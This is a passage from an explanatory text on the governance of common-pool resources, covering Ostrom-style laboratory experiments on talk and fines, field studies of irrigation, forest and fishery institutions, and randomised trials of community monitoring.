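where C₁ is the cost of working out and agreeing on the rules, C₂ the short-term cost of adjusting to them, and C₃ the long-term cost of monitoring and upkeep. New rules are possible only if this holds for enough users to carry the decision, whether that means a majority, everyone or a few leaders.

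Users of the same resource can disagree sharply about whether limiting its use would benefit them. In West Basin, the coastal cities were losing their wells and stood to gain from almost any cut in pumping. Hawthorne's officials thought an agreement would take away water their city needed. If the settlement had required every user's consent, Hawthorne alone could have blocked it, however well the others had designed it.

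## What do experiments show about talk, fines and self-chosen rules?

The pumpers of West Basin held meetings, signed a contract and had a judge who could step in, so it is hard to tell which saved their groundwater. In a laboratory, researchers can let one group of players talk, let another impose fines, and keep everything else the same. Ostrom, Gardner and Walker did this with the token game, in which eight players earn 40 per cent of the maximum surplus at the Nash equilibrium.

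### One change at a time

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom and colleagues compared agreements alone, fines alone and the two together. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought agreements were mere words unless somebody could enforce them. Ostrom (2005) gives results from this series of experiments in the later book chapter *Studying Action Situations in the Lab*. The players sat at separate terminals and chose privately for 20 to 30 rounds.

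| What the players could do | Tokens per player | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 25 | 39%, but the cost of the fines cancelled the gain |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of the fines |
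| Choose their own limit and fines (four groups that did) | 25 | 93% |
| Choose their own limit and fines (two groups that did not) | 25 | 56% |

**Without talk or fines**, the groups with 10 tokens per player came close to the equilibrium. Those with 25 did much worse than the theory of selfish players predicts, and earned slightly less than if they had left the resource alone. Hardly anyone put in the predicted 8 tokens. Many players instead followed a rule of thumb, putting in more if a token in the resource had earned over 5 cents in the last round and less if it had earned under 5. The total therefore climbed until the returns collapsed, then fell and climbed again.

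These swings waste money even if the average total stays the same. A steady total of 70 tokens gives a surplus of 35 cents a round. If the total alternates between 50 and 90, the surplus alternates between 275 cents and −405, an average loss of 65 cents a round. Poor coordination, rather than greed, therefore caused some of the waste in these groups.

**With repeated talk**, the players sat in a circle before each round and then went back to their terminals. Afterwards they learned the total, but not who had put in what. In the 10-token groups, players exceeded the agreed number on 19 of 368 occasions. In the 25-token groups, where one cheat could harm the others much more, they did so 13 per cent of the time. Ostrom puts the average for these groups at 62 per cent of the best surplus, but the figure is 73 per cent in a table she takes from later work by Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James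 Walker.

**With fines but no talk**, players could see one another's choices and pay between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from somebody else. They paid to fine others, though selfish players would have left that expense to someone else, and they did so more often when fining was cheaper. They mostly fined the heaviest users. A few players who had been fined took revenge on light users, whom they suspected of fining them.

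**One conversation followed by fines** worked far better than fines alone. After subtracting the cost of the fines, these groups kept 69 per cent of the largest possible surplus, about as much as groups that talked before every round and had no fines. Fines may therefore be most useful to people who can meet only rarely.

To test self-chosen fines, the researchers invited experienced players back to discuss how many tokens to put in, whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups agreed on a limit and on fines of 10 cents to a dollar, and they then broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. In the other two groups the rate was 42 per cent.

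The 93 per cent these four groups achieved is the most striking result in the table, but the evidence for it is thin. There were only six groups, and these four selected themselves by reaching an agreement. Players who trust one another are more likely both to reach an agreement and to keep it, so we cannot tell how the other two groups would have done if someone had imposed the same limit and fines on them.

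### Why talk works

Under standard theory, a promise to put in 4.5 tokens is cheap talk because nobody can enforce it. Ostrom and Walker (1989), in *Communication in a Commons*, report that players used their conversations to work out which total would earn the most, agree on how to reach it, and deal with anyone who broke the agreement. They could not tell who had cheated, so they scolded the culprit without naming anyone. Ostrom quotes one complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Cheats often returned to the agreed number after such a scolding.

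Working out the best total would help even selfish players avoid the worst swings, but it would not stop them from cheating. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, considers two explanations for why people cooperate more after talking, even when they will play only once. Talking may make them feel like a group, or it may activate social norms, such as the norm of keeping promises. Bicchieri argues for the second explanation. The token game supports this view, since players were indignant about broken promises and a reproach was often enough to correct the offender. Hearing seven other people promise restraint also gives a conditional cooperator a reason to expect it from them.

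Outside the laboratory, somebody has to organise a meeting before users can talk. Ostrom and Walker ran three experiments in which players had to pay for the chance to talk. Every group managed this to some degree and used the resource more efficiently as a result, but the difficulty of paying for it left players less able to coordinate or deal with cheats. This illustrates, on a small scale, Robert Bates's objection that making rules is itself a dilemma.

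### People who are left out, and people who have more

Schmitt, Swope and Walker tested what happens if only six of the eight players can talk. In one version the two outsiders were people who could put in as many of their 25 tokens as they liked. In another they were people who had to put in between 4 and 12, and in a third a computer picked a random number in that range for each of them. Ostrom reproduces the results:

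| Who could talk | Rounds with an agreement | Choices that broke it | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight players | 95% | 13% | 73% |
| Six, with two unrestricted outsiders | 31% | 50% | 6% |
| Six, with two restricted outsiders | 98% | 16% | 80% |
| Six, with two computer players | 64% | 15% | 69% |

Two unrestricted outsiders were enough to remove most of the benefit of talking. They put in more than the insiders did, and because everyone saw only the total, an insider could cheat and blame them. When the outsiders faced a limit, even a generous one, the insiders could agree and mostly kept their word. This is good experimental support for Ostrom's principle about user boundaries, because it shows that a few unrestricted outsiders can undermine restraint among the insiders. In West Basin, the signatories stuck to their agreement although Hawthorne kept pumping, but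 they could measure what Hawthorne took and knew whom to blame.

Inequality among players did less damage. Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and Walker gave four players 24 tokens each and the other four only 8 each. The players had to agree on both the total to invest in the shared resource and each player's share of it. Without talking, they earned about 49 per cent of the maximum possible surplus. When they could talk, they invested close to the best total of 56 tokens, even in sessions where players had bid for the larger endowments at auction.

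Van Klingeren (2020), in *Playing nice in the sandbox*, studied inequality together with social divisions. In her experiment, 344 people in Britain and the Netherlands fished from a simulated lake in groups of four for 40 periods. Some groups had unequal endowments. In others, she divided the players into two camps on a trivial criterion and used a quiz to strengthen the bonds within each camp. Contrary to her hypothesis, unequal endowments alone increased cooperation, but cooperation fell when the inequality coincided with the division into camps. Inequality and social division may also have coincided at Bodrum, where small-scale fishers were in conflict with large operators. However, quiz teams are a very mild substitute for real social divisions.

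### A resource that grows back

In the token game, each choice is a single number, and the resource is fully restored before the next round. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game that is more like a fishery. Five players move figures around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid starts with 210 tokens, and the rate at which new ones appear depends on the density of those remaining. Players who take everything at once soon face an empty screen. A group that keeps the grid half full until just before the end can collect about 665 tokens in four minutes.

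The researchers put 165 people into 33 groups. Each group played three periods with neither talk nor fines, and three with talk, fines or both. Half the groups played the periods without talk or fines first, and half played them last. When talk was allowed, players typed messages to each other before a period began. When fines were allowed, a player could give up one token at any time during the period to fine another player two.

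Groups that at first could neither talk nor issue fines emptied the field in about 90 seconds, and even faster in their second and third periods. Groups that could talk often agreed to leave the field alone for a fixed time so that it could fill up. In the statistical analysis, being able to talk raised a group's harvest by 92 tokens a period, while being able to fine raised it by only 4, which could easily be chance. Groups that had talked in the first three periods kept cooperating after they lost the chance to talk.

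Fines probably failed because they were hard to interpret. A player who lost two tokens could not tell whether the offence was taking too many tokens, moving too fast or harvesting in the wrong place. Fined players slowed down if their group could talk, but in groups that could not talk they behaved like everybody else. Many players in groups that could not talk also said they were reluctant to fine anyone because they feared retaliation, and about 13 per cent of those fined did retaliate.

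Janssen and colleagues also noticed that, after losing both talk and fines, groups that had used the fines cooperated less, but groups that had left them unused did not. The researchers suggest that punishing people eroded the agreements. The groups that used fines may also have had weaker agreements from the start.

Players in this experiment communicated by message, so talk can work without face-to-face contact. An earlier replication of the token game by Rocco and Warglien found that computer messages helped much less than talking in person. Messages may work better in the growing field because a rule like "nobody moves for the first minute" is easy to put in a message and everyone can see who breaks it.

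### When fines help

Many economists who expect fines to work are thinking of a different kind of experiment, in which players contribute to a common fund. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known example in 2000. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose over time when players could pay to fine one another and fell when they could not. In that game, each contribution is worth the same to the group however much the others give, so the group does best when everyone gives everything, and anyone who gives less is plainly holding back. In the token game, the group does best when players put in only some of their tokens, so a player who puts in 6 may be greedy or may have miscalculated.

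Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested whether this difference matters, using a shared resource whose costs and benefits are not proportional to what people put in, as in the token game. Fines did not increase cooperation or the yield, whether or not the players could also make agreements. Talk worked much better and made fines unnecessary. This seems to contradict the earlier result that one conversation followed by fines achieved 85 per cent of the best surplus. The conflict is smaller once the cost of the fines is subtracted, which leaves 69 per cent, about the same as repeated talk alone achieved.

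Players can also fine the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the common-fund game with students in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often fined people who had contributed more than they had. The revenge in the token game was rare by comparison. Being able to fine did little for cooperation in those cities, so a community in which generous people get punished would do better without this kind of fine.

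Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that most experiments make punishment look worse than it is, because each player has to decide alone whether to punish. In the small societies that anthropologists have studied, people gossip first and act only if most of the group thinks punishment is justified. In their mathematical model, people signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others are too. Each punisher loses less as more people join in. Punishment can then spread even if few people are willing to do it at first, and it makes the average member better off.

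Fines can also work if the rules make clear what they are for. Marco Casari and Charles Plott based an experiment on the *Carte di Regola*, a system that villages in the Italian Alps used for centuries. The villagers agreed on limits and penalties in advance, and anyone who reported a violation usually got a share of the fine. In the experiment, a player could pay to inspect another player's choice. If the inspected player had taken more than the announced limit, they paid the inspector a fine for each excess unit.

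Without inspections, Casari and Plott's students at Caltech kept only 28 per cent of the largest possible surplus. When the fines were high enough to make restraint the selfish choice, the share rose to 94 per cent, or 77 per cent after the cost of inspections. The players inspected almost every choice, far more often than they needed to, and those who took the least from the resource inspected the most. Casari and Plott conclude that some people enjoy punishing others, and that the Alpine system made good use of this spite by rewarding inspectors only when they caught a real offender. The system also fits the results of the game between the two farmers, in which a larger reward for watching reduced theft but a larger fine did not.

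### A rule from outside

Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran a laboratory experiment in school buildings in rural Colombia with more than 200 villagers, all of whom used local forests or water. In groups of eight, each villager chose how many months a year to spend gathering wood, using a table that showed how the payoff depended on the group's total. Without talking, they earned about 58 per cent of the best possible amount in the last rounds. Talking face to face raised this to 76 per cent.

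Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis then compared talk with regulation. After ten ordinary rounds, five groups were allowed to talk. Five other groups instead got a rule that nobody should spend more than one month in the forest, which was the best choice for the group. In each round, the experimenter rolled a die to decide, with even odds, whether to inspect anyone, and then drew one villager's number out of a hat. Each of the eight villagers in a group therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected. An inspected villager who had broken the rule paid a penalty, but the others did not learn whether that person had broken it. Ostrom calls these odds low but realistic for a forest in rural Colombia.

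The villagers under the rule took more wood and earned less than those who could talk, although standard theory predicted that even a weakly enforced rule would do some good. *Local Environment Control and Institutional Crowding-out* concludes that the rule failed because the villagers became more self-interested once they faced it. Before, they had balanced their own earnings against the group's. Under the rule, they seem to have considered the risk of getting caught rather than whether taking more was decent.

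The villagers' own choices became more selfish when the rule was introduced. This is better evidence that the rule did harm than the gap between the two sets of groups, much of which could come from the benefits of talk. The experiment does not show that outside enforcement always fails, because it tested a weak version that the villagers had no part in designing and never saw catch anyone.

Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach found something similar in an experiment with pairs of people. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters increased the amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine the trustee for returning less than they asked for. Trustees returned the least when an investor demanded a lot and threatened a fine, and the most when an investor could have threatened one but chose not to. People seem to take the choice not to threaten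 a fine as a sign of trust.

Forcing people to disclose what they take can also backfire. In *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior* (Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues, 2020), groups of four students shared a resource for 20 rounds. Whatever the others did, a student earned most by taking the maximum of 10 tokens, but if all four did so, they earned nothing. If each took 5, each earned 7.5 units. In some groups, the computer showed everyone's choices without names. In others, students decided whether to reveal their own, and these groups took less on average. One likely reason is that people who see every choice tend to copy the top earner, who in this game is whoever took the most. If restrained players are more willing to reveal what they took, the others see mainly restrained choices. Nobody knew whose choices they were seeing, so the experiment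 is not evidence against monitoring like Valencia's, where farmers know who opened which gate.

### Small stakes, short games and students

Most of these players were students who earned the price of a meal. Dubois and colleagues paid an average of €13, and van Klingeren about 15 pounds or euros. People might be more careful, or more ruthless, with larger sums. Two experiments paid more. The Colombian villagers averaged about 7,900 pesos for two or three hours, slightly more than a normal day's wage, and could have earned 12,900 by cooperating fully. Casari and Plott paid more than three times as much as Ostrom's team had. Players in both experiments still overused the resource without talk or fines, so small payments do not explain the overuse.

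The success of talk may depend more on the stakes. Players broke more promises in the 25-token game than in the 10-token game, and no experimenter can tempt players as strongly as a Valencian farmer was tempted when a whole crop depended on stealing water.

The short duration of the games matters too. When John Dickhaut and colleagues had investors and trustees play twice, 20 of the 23 trustees returned more in the first round than the investor had sent them. In the second round, which everyone knew was the last, only 7 of the 19 investors who trusted the same trustee again made a profit. Neighbours on a canal have more time to build up grudges than students who will part within an hour. But they seldom know when they will deal with each other for the last time, which should make cooperation easier.

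Villagers and students behaved much alike in the basic game, but how much villagers gained from talking depended on their lives outside it. Cardenas found that talk helped most in groups whose members already shared a resource such as a mangrove, and less where differences in wealth were large. An average from a university laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how much talk would help in a particular village.

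Behaviour in these games is somewhat related to behaviour at work. Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt (2011) had Brazilian fishers play a common-fund game and then looked at their equipment. Fishers who contributed more in the game tended to use nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape, as did those who were more patient in a separate test. This suggests that the games measure a real willingness to cooperate, but it does not show that talk or fines would change how the same people fish.

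Experimenters also provide much of the order that real users have to create for themselves. They keep outsiders from harvesting and record every player's earnings correctly, and players who impose fines don't have to face the people they fined afterwards. Randomised trials in real communities come closer to testing whether people can manage without that help.

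## How well have Ostrom's conclusions stood up, and where does self-governance fail?

We cannot infer from Ostrom's long-lived cases how often users succeed, or whether the design principles are the reason. Ferraro and Agrawal (2021), in *Synthesizing evidence in sustainability science through harmonized experiments*, call Ostrom's 1990 book a demonstration by counterexample. To go further, researchers have compared farmers' canals with governments' canals, counted how many of the principles successful and failed groups had, and set up monitoring in randomly chosen villages. The comparisons between existing groups strongly support Ostrom's conclusions. The randomised trials also support them, but found only modest effects.

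### Farmers and irrigation departments

The political scientist Shui Yan Tang rated the 47 irrigation systems that Ostrom's team had recorded on whether the farmers kept the rules and whether the canals were in good repair. Tang and Ostrom report in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* that government agencies ran 14 of the systems, and that six of these (43 per cent) did well on both counts. Merrey, in *Institutional Design Principles for Accountability in Large Irrigation Systems*, gives figures from Tang showing that 29 of the 47 systems did well on both. That leaves 23 successes (70 per cent) among the other 33 systems, most of which farmers ran themselves.

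Tang also found that government systems did well only where the farmers along a branch of the canal had their own body to make rules for that branch. Eight of the 14 government systems had such bodies, and six of those did well. The agency governed the other six systems alone, and none of them did well. If the six successes had fallen at random among the 14 systems, the chance that all six would have had a farmers' body would be less than one in a hundred.

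Tang and Ostrom blame the incentives of officials. Nearly all the agencies got their money from the government, whether or not the farmers were satisfied. At Gondalpur in Pakistan, the irrigation department received a fixed sum for each kilometre of the larger canals. Its official water rotation ignored differences between fields, so the farmers ran an unofficial one that gave extra time to sandy or high ground. Farmers who ran their own systems usually held general meetings, and at Oaig-Daya in the Philippines anyone who missed one had to pay a fine.

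Farmers do not always want an association, however. The Thai irrigation department encouraged one at Amphoe Choke Chai, but natural flooding already gave the farmers enough water and few of them joined. At Kaset Samakee, near the head of the same project, the soil was porous and the farmers had no other source of water. Most of them followed the schedule and cleaned the ditches.

Water supply also complicates Tang's comparison. All 21 systems with enough water did well on both counts, compared with 8 of the 26 that were short of it. Farmers find it easier to wait their turn when water is plentiful, but waiting their turn also makes the water go further. Tang's figures can't separate these explanations. If the government systems tended to be in drier places, part of the farmer-run systems' advantage came from having more water.

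Wai Fung Lam's study of Nepal deals better with such differences, because all the systems are in one country and Lam allowed for variation in their surroundings. He measured the physical condition of the canals, how much water reached farmers at the tail end, and crop production. The systems that farmers governed did better on all three. But they also tended to be smaller, and John Ambler of the Ford Foundation worried that their size was the real reason. The researchers then added some larger farmer-run systems and some smaller government ones. When the database had grown to 229 systems, those run by farmers still performed better.

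Nepal's canals provide the best comparative evidence for self-government in irrigation, but nobody assigned them to farmers or officials at random. Farmers may have built canals where cooperation was already easy and left the difficult sites to the government.

Edella Schlager studied 44 fishing groups, none of them managed by a government. Thirty-three had informal rules on who could fish in a place and how, and the other 11 had no organisation at all. These figures show that fishers often organise, but not that they manage fish better than a state would.

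### Forests and their guards

In 1992 Ostrom's colleagues began to design a research programme in which researchers measure trees and interview forest users in several countries. Tanya Hayes used its data on 163 forests, 76 of them legally protected government forests and 87 under other arrangements. Foresters had rated each forest's density on a five-point scale, and the protected forests were no denser than the rest. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users. Groups that did more monitoring had denser forests, even after the researchers allowed for formal organisation, dependence on the forest and ties among members.

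Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal examined changes over time in 152 forests, which is more informative than a single rating of each forest. Forests were more likely to regenerate where local enforcement was strong and users worked together to improve them. Regeneration was also more likely in small and medium-sized forests with little commercial value, where there was less to gain by cheating.

Monitoring may also be a response to damage. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, cite two Indian studies with opposite results. In the Kumaon Himalaya, forests were in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months of the year. In the other study, of 95 community-managed forests, those with a guard were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre, who carried out this second study, concluded that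 villagers hire guards because their forest is already in trouble. A survey that records guards and forest condition at only one point in time would make these guards look harmful even if they were helping.

A comparison of two forests in the Middle Hills of Nepal shows why it may matter who employs the guards. At Jylachitti, every household helped pay two guards, and the users supervised them. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people had begun to take too much timber. But the municipality at Dhulikhel had also banned villagers from gathering fallen twigs and leaf litter, which custom allowed. That unreasonable rule may have contributed to the overuse as much as the unsupervised guards did.

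### Testing the design principles

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that assessed Ostrom's principles and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), with an average of 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33, so the critics relied more on argument than on field evidence. The reviewers also recorded whether each of 77 detailed cases was a success and which principles it had. The table gives the results, with percentages calculated from their counts. 4A means that somebody monitors, and 4B means that the monitors are users or answer to them.

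| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2B. Fit between use and upkeep | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
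| 4A. Monitors exist | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| 4B. Monitors answer to users | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 7. Recognition of rights | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

For each principle, success was nearly twice as common, or more, among groups that followed it as among those that didn't. The principle of clear boundaries between users and outsiders attracts the most criticism, yet only 2 of the 24 groups without such boundaries succeeded. The evidence is weakest for nested enterprises. For almost every principle, at least one group succeeded without it, which is consistent with Ostrom's refusal in 1990 to call any of them necessary.

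Many of these counts are small because the original researchers didn't mention a principle, and Cox and colleagues then left it blank. The gaps may not be random. A researcher who knows that a village has kept its forest will look for the reasons and is likely to describe the guards at length, but might not mention the same guards if the forest had been ruined.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases, so their study is not an independent test. They set a stricter standard for success, requiring that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users had no problems with conflict or trust. The 39 successes had an average of 8.7 of the 11 principles, and the 30 failures had an average of 4.3.

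| Principles present | Irrigation systems that succeeded | Fisheries that succeeded | Forests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| More than 9 | 86% | 100% | 83% |

Baggio and colleagues also write that every case with 10 or 11 principles succeeded, but this does not match their figures for irrigation and forests. Either way, groups with most of the principles did far better than groups with few.

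They then asked which combinations of principles were associated with success. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, treats each case as a whole. A condition is necessary if success never occurs without it, and sufficient if it can produce success by itself. Only 27 cases had the complete information the method needs, so the researchers ran it on those 27, then twice on all 69, counting every gap first as "absent" and then as "present", to see which results held.

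Rules that suit local conditions, and costs in proportion to benefits, were important in irrigation, fishing and forestry alike. Clearly defining who may use the resource mattered most where the resource moves, as tuna do, and monitoring mattered more where it stays in place. This makes sense, since monitors can see the stump of a cut tree, but fishing leaves no visible trace in the sea. But the fisheries data are the weakest. For 13 of the 20 fisheries, nobody could tell whether the monitors were accountable to the users.

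The reasoning may also be partly circular. The coding scheme that Baggio and colleagues cite for overall success includes collective-choice arrangements and equity as well as the state of the resource. To the extent that taking part in rule-making counts as success, the two are linked by definition.

Most of the evidence comes from groups that have had time to adjust their rules. Sirak Robele Gari and colleagues (2017) found that the principles fit young institutions less well. One young institution is a scheme in Tajikistan in which tenants lease plots of forest. *Past management affects success of current joint forestry management institutions in Tajikistan* finds that the scheme met four of the eight principles, partly met two, and failed on collective choice and conflict resolution. Even the principles it met look weaker on closer inspection. The scheme passed on boundaries because everyone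 knew who the legal tenants were, but their selection had not been fully transparent and some villagers did not accept the result.

### Why success and good rules may go together anyway

People who trust one another find it easier to set up monitoring, and they may also look after a forest better without it. Suppose that monitoring has no effect, and that people trust one another in 50 of 100 villages. Forty of the trusting villages set up monitoring, but only 10 of the distrustful ones do. Eight in ten trusting villages have a healthy forest, compared with two in ten distrustful villages, whether or not they monitor.

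| | Trusting villages with healthy forests | Distrustful villages with healthy forests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitoring | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Without monitoring | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A survey would find more than twice as many healthy forests in the monitored villages, even though the monitoring had no effect on the forests. Researchers can correct for trust if they measure it well, as Gibson and his colleagues tried to do, but the villages may also differ in ways that nobody has thought to measure.

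The published cases are not a fair sample of communities either. In *Successfully governing the commons*, Trawick thought it strange that the literature on common property had so few examples from the Peruvian Andes, a region with an ancient tradition of irrigation. Anthropologists had done plenty of work there, but most had described communities in trouble, whereas Trawick's own case was a success. Which communities end up in a database depends on where scholars go and what they consider worth writing about, and counting more published cases does not remove this bias.

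### Six trials of community monitoring

Random assignment removes selection bias, because chance decides which villages get the institution. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated trials in six countries, in which 400 communities were assigned to start monitoring and 347 were not. Purohit gives the details in a policy brief of the same title.

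| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities assigned to monitoring | Comparison communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Urban surface water | Pollution by residents and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Outsiders taking timber and other products | 39 | 37 |
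| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

In every country except China, the programme began with community workshops. The organisers, usually charities, had local monitors chosen, trained them and paid them an amount suited to local conditions. For at least a year, the monitors reported every month or quarter on the state of the water or forest. The findings went to residents through leaflets or meetings, and in most countries also to a body that managed the resource. The researchers then measured things like forest loss, pollution and the electricity that wells used, and surveyed residents in both sets of communities.

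Across the six countries combined, monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's knowledge of it and satisfaction with it. These effects, which Slough and colleagues call modest, were largest where overuse was most severe. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, which the researchers define as people's disapproval of damaging behaviour and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attribute to differences in existing institutions.

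These averages include communities that were supposed to monitor but did not. If half the communities in a trial took up monitoring and use fell by 4 per cent on average, use fell by about 8 per cent where people did monitor, provided that the programme had no effect elsewhere. This difference matters little in five of the countries, where at least 80 per cent of communities monitored in every quarter, but it matters a great deal in Brazil.

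Brazil's trial took place in the state of Ceará, where communities rely increasingly on groundwater but did not monitor it. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities took up monitoring, despite careful preparation. Uptake was less likely where leaders, or residents in general, found it hard to coordinate. According to Purohit, another obstacle was that the measuring devices did not work in some communities, and the organisations running the programme also had less of a presence on the ground than in other countries.

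Communities that struggle to coordinate are the most likely to lack rules for their water, and in Ceará they were also the least likely to adopt monitoring when outsiders offered it. Robert Bates's objection that setting up an institution is itself a dilemma therefore still holds even when outsiders bear much of the cost.

The trials tested only one principle, monitoring, which outsiders introduced into communities that had not chosen it. They did not give users the power to exclude strangers, choose their own penalties or rewrite their rules. If the principles work mainly in combination, as Baggio and colleagues argue, monitoring by itself should have only a modest effect, and we can learn little about the whole set from finding one. The trials also did not test what Ostrom thought most important in the old cases, that people had worked out the rules for themselves.

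A year is also too short to show whether an institution will last, especially if outsiders pay the monitors. *The Concept, Practice, Application, and Results of Locally Based Monitoring* notes that many monitoring programmes stopped when their funding ended. In some places, termites ate reports that nobody had used.

Outside help can even damage existing cooperation. The farmers of Tanrwan, in the Indian state of Bihar, used to repair their channels twice a year and patrol the canal against theft. In 1978 a development agency set up an official society there, with bylaws modelled on a standard text of 42 clauses. It told the farmers to line their channels with brick and adopt a rotation that did not suit their land. The farmers wanted to let the earth settle before laying the bricks, and the agency mistook the delay for a lack of cooperation. The agency had not arranged for records of the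 materials, and the society's leader later faced accusations of embezzlement that nobody could resolve. Tang and Ostrom report that the farmers cooperated less afterwards than they had before the agency arrived.

### Who gets left out

A group that protects its resource by excluding outsiders may be excluding people who need it. As villagers in Sulawesi took up commercial tree crops, new ideas of community and inheritance helped block some people's claims to land. Inequality can also persist within the group, as in Törbel, where the hay rule gave families with more hay land a larger share of the common grass.

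Powerful people can also take over the meetings at which members are supposed to make the rules. Some of the critics whom Cox and colleagues review don't object to collective choice itself, but complain that it may exist only in form while local elites or officials make the decisions.

Defenders of Ostrom can point out that private owners and governments exclude people too, and that some user groups protect their weakest members. In the Taos Valley of New Mexico, irrigation communities normally divide both water and work according to how much land each member has. When water is scarce, they change the rule so that everyone has enough to survive. But the design principles don't require this. Under principle 3, *most* of the people affected should be able to take part in changing the rules, but a majority can still vote against the landless.

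Whether an unequal village counts as a success depends on what researchers measure. Cox and colleagues looked for successful long-term management of the environment, which a village might achieve by denying firewood to poor families. Baggio and colleagues would reject such a case if it led to conflict, but poor families may suffer without protesting. Ostrom counted an institution as robust if it lasted, and unfair institutions can last for centuries.

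Studies that report several outcomes often find mixed results. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* describes a study of collective resource management in Tanzania, which found somewhat better food security but no change in wealth or health. A similar programme in Namibia improved health, but school attendance did not keep pace with that in communities outside the programme. *Individual and community empowerment improve resource users' perceptions of community-based conservation effectiveness* (Fidler, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports the opinions of resource users in Kenya and Tanzania. These opinions are useful because the users live with the rules, but people can be pleased with a programme even as fish stocks decline.

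### Resources too large for one group

Most of Ostrom's cases were small enough for people to know one another, at least along their own stretch of canal. In a survey of irrigators' associations in the Philippines, Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi found that collective action was harder in large associations. It was also harder in six kinds of circumstances if we count size among them:

- water was plentiful everywhere;
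- farmers upstream had far more water than farmers downstream;
- the association was large;
- the population was sparse;
- many households did not farm;
- irrigation was new to the area.

The difficulty with plentiful water fits the case of Amphoe Choke Chai, where farmers didn't need an association, and the difficulty with new irrigation fits the weaker results for young institutions. Fujita and colleagues also found signs that adequate support from state agencies could overcome these obstacles.

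Ostrom's answer to the problem of size was to nest small groups inside larger ones. Merrey notes that very large self-governing irrigation systems exist in Nepal, the United States and Argentina, so size alone does not rule out self-government. But large systems do need some way for the groups to bind one another. In West Basin, for example, 500 users had a court that could make their agreement compulsory.

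No such court exists for the atmosphere. Ostrom argued that cities, firms and regions should cut their carbon emissions without waiting for a global treaty, partly because they gain directly from things like cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Those gains give them a reason to make some cuts, but not the further cuts that mainly benefit other people, which are what make the climate a commons problem.

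### Neighbours who made no promise

A group's success can attract outsiders who undermine it. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes fishers in the Gulf of California who set up and enforced their own marine reserves. Stocks recovered quickly. Word spread along the coast, and boats from elsewhere came to poach. Without effective government backing, the local fishers could not keep the poachers out, and they soon began to break their own rules too. As in the token game with unrestricted outsiders, they had little reason to hold back once strangers were taking the benefit.

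Quick results can also strengthen a group. In south-western Madagascar, villages closed some of their octopus grounds for part of the year, which raised catches and incomes. According to *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*, villages in the Velondriake area later banned destructive fishing methods, extended the closures to mangroves and created six permanent reserves. They also obtained legal status for the area. The short closures may have taught people to work together, but the villages that managed to organise them may already have been good at cooperating.

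Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The cultural evolution of collective property rights for sustainable resource governance*, built a mathematical model of many groups that can take from one another's resources. In the model, groups have to secure their boundaries before limits on their own use can spread. Once a group can keep outsiders away, its members benefit from restraint, and other groups see the results and copy its rules. This may explain why the Mexican reserves failed and how good institutions spread. The model is theoretical, so histories of real groups are needed to show how often institutions spread this way.

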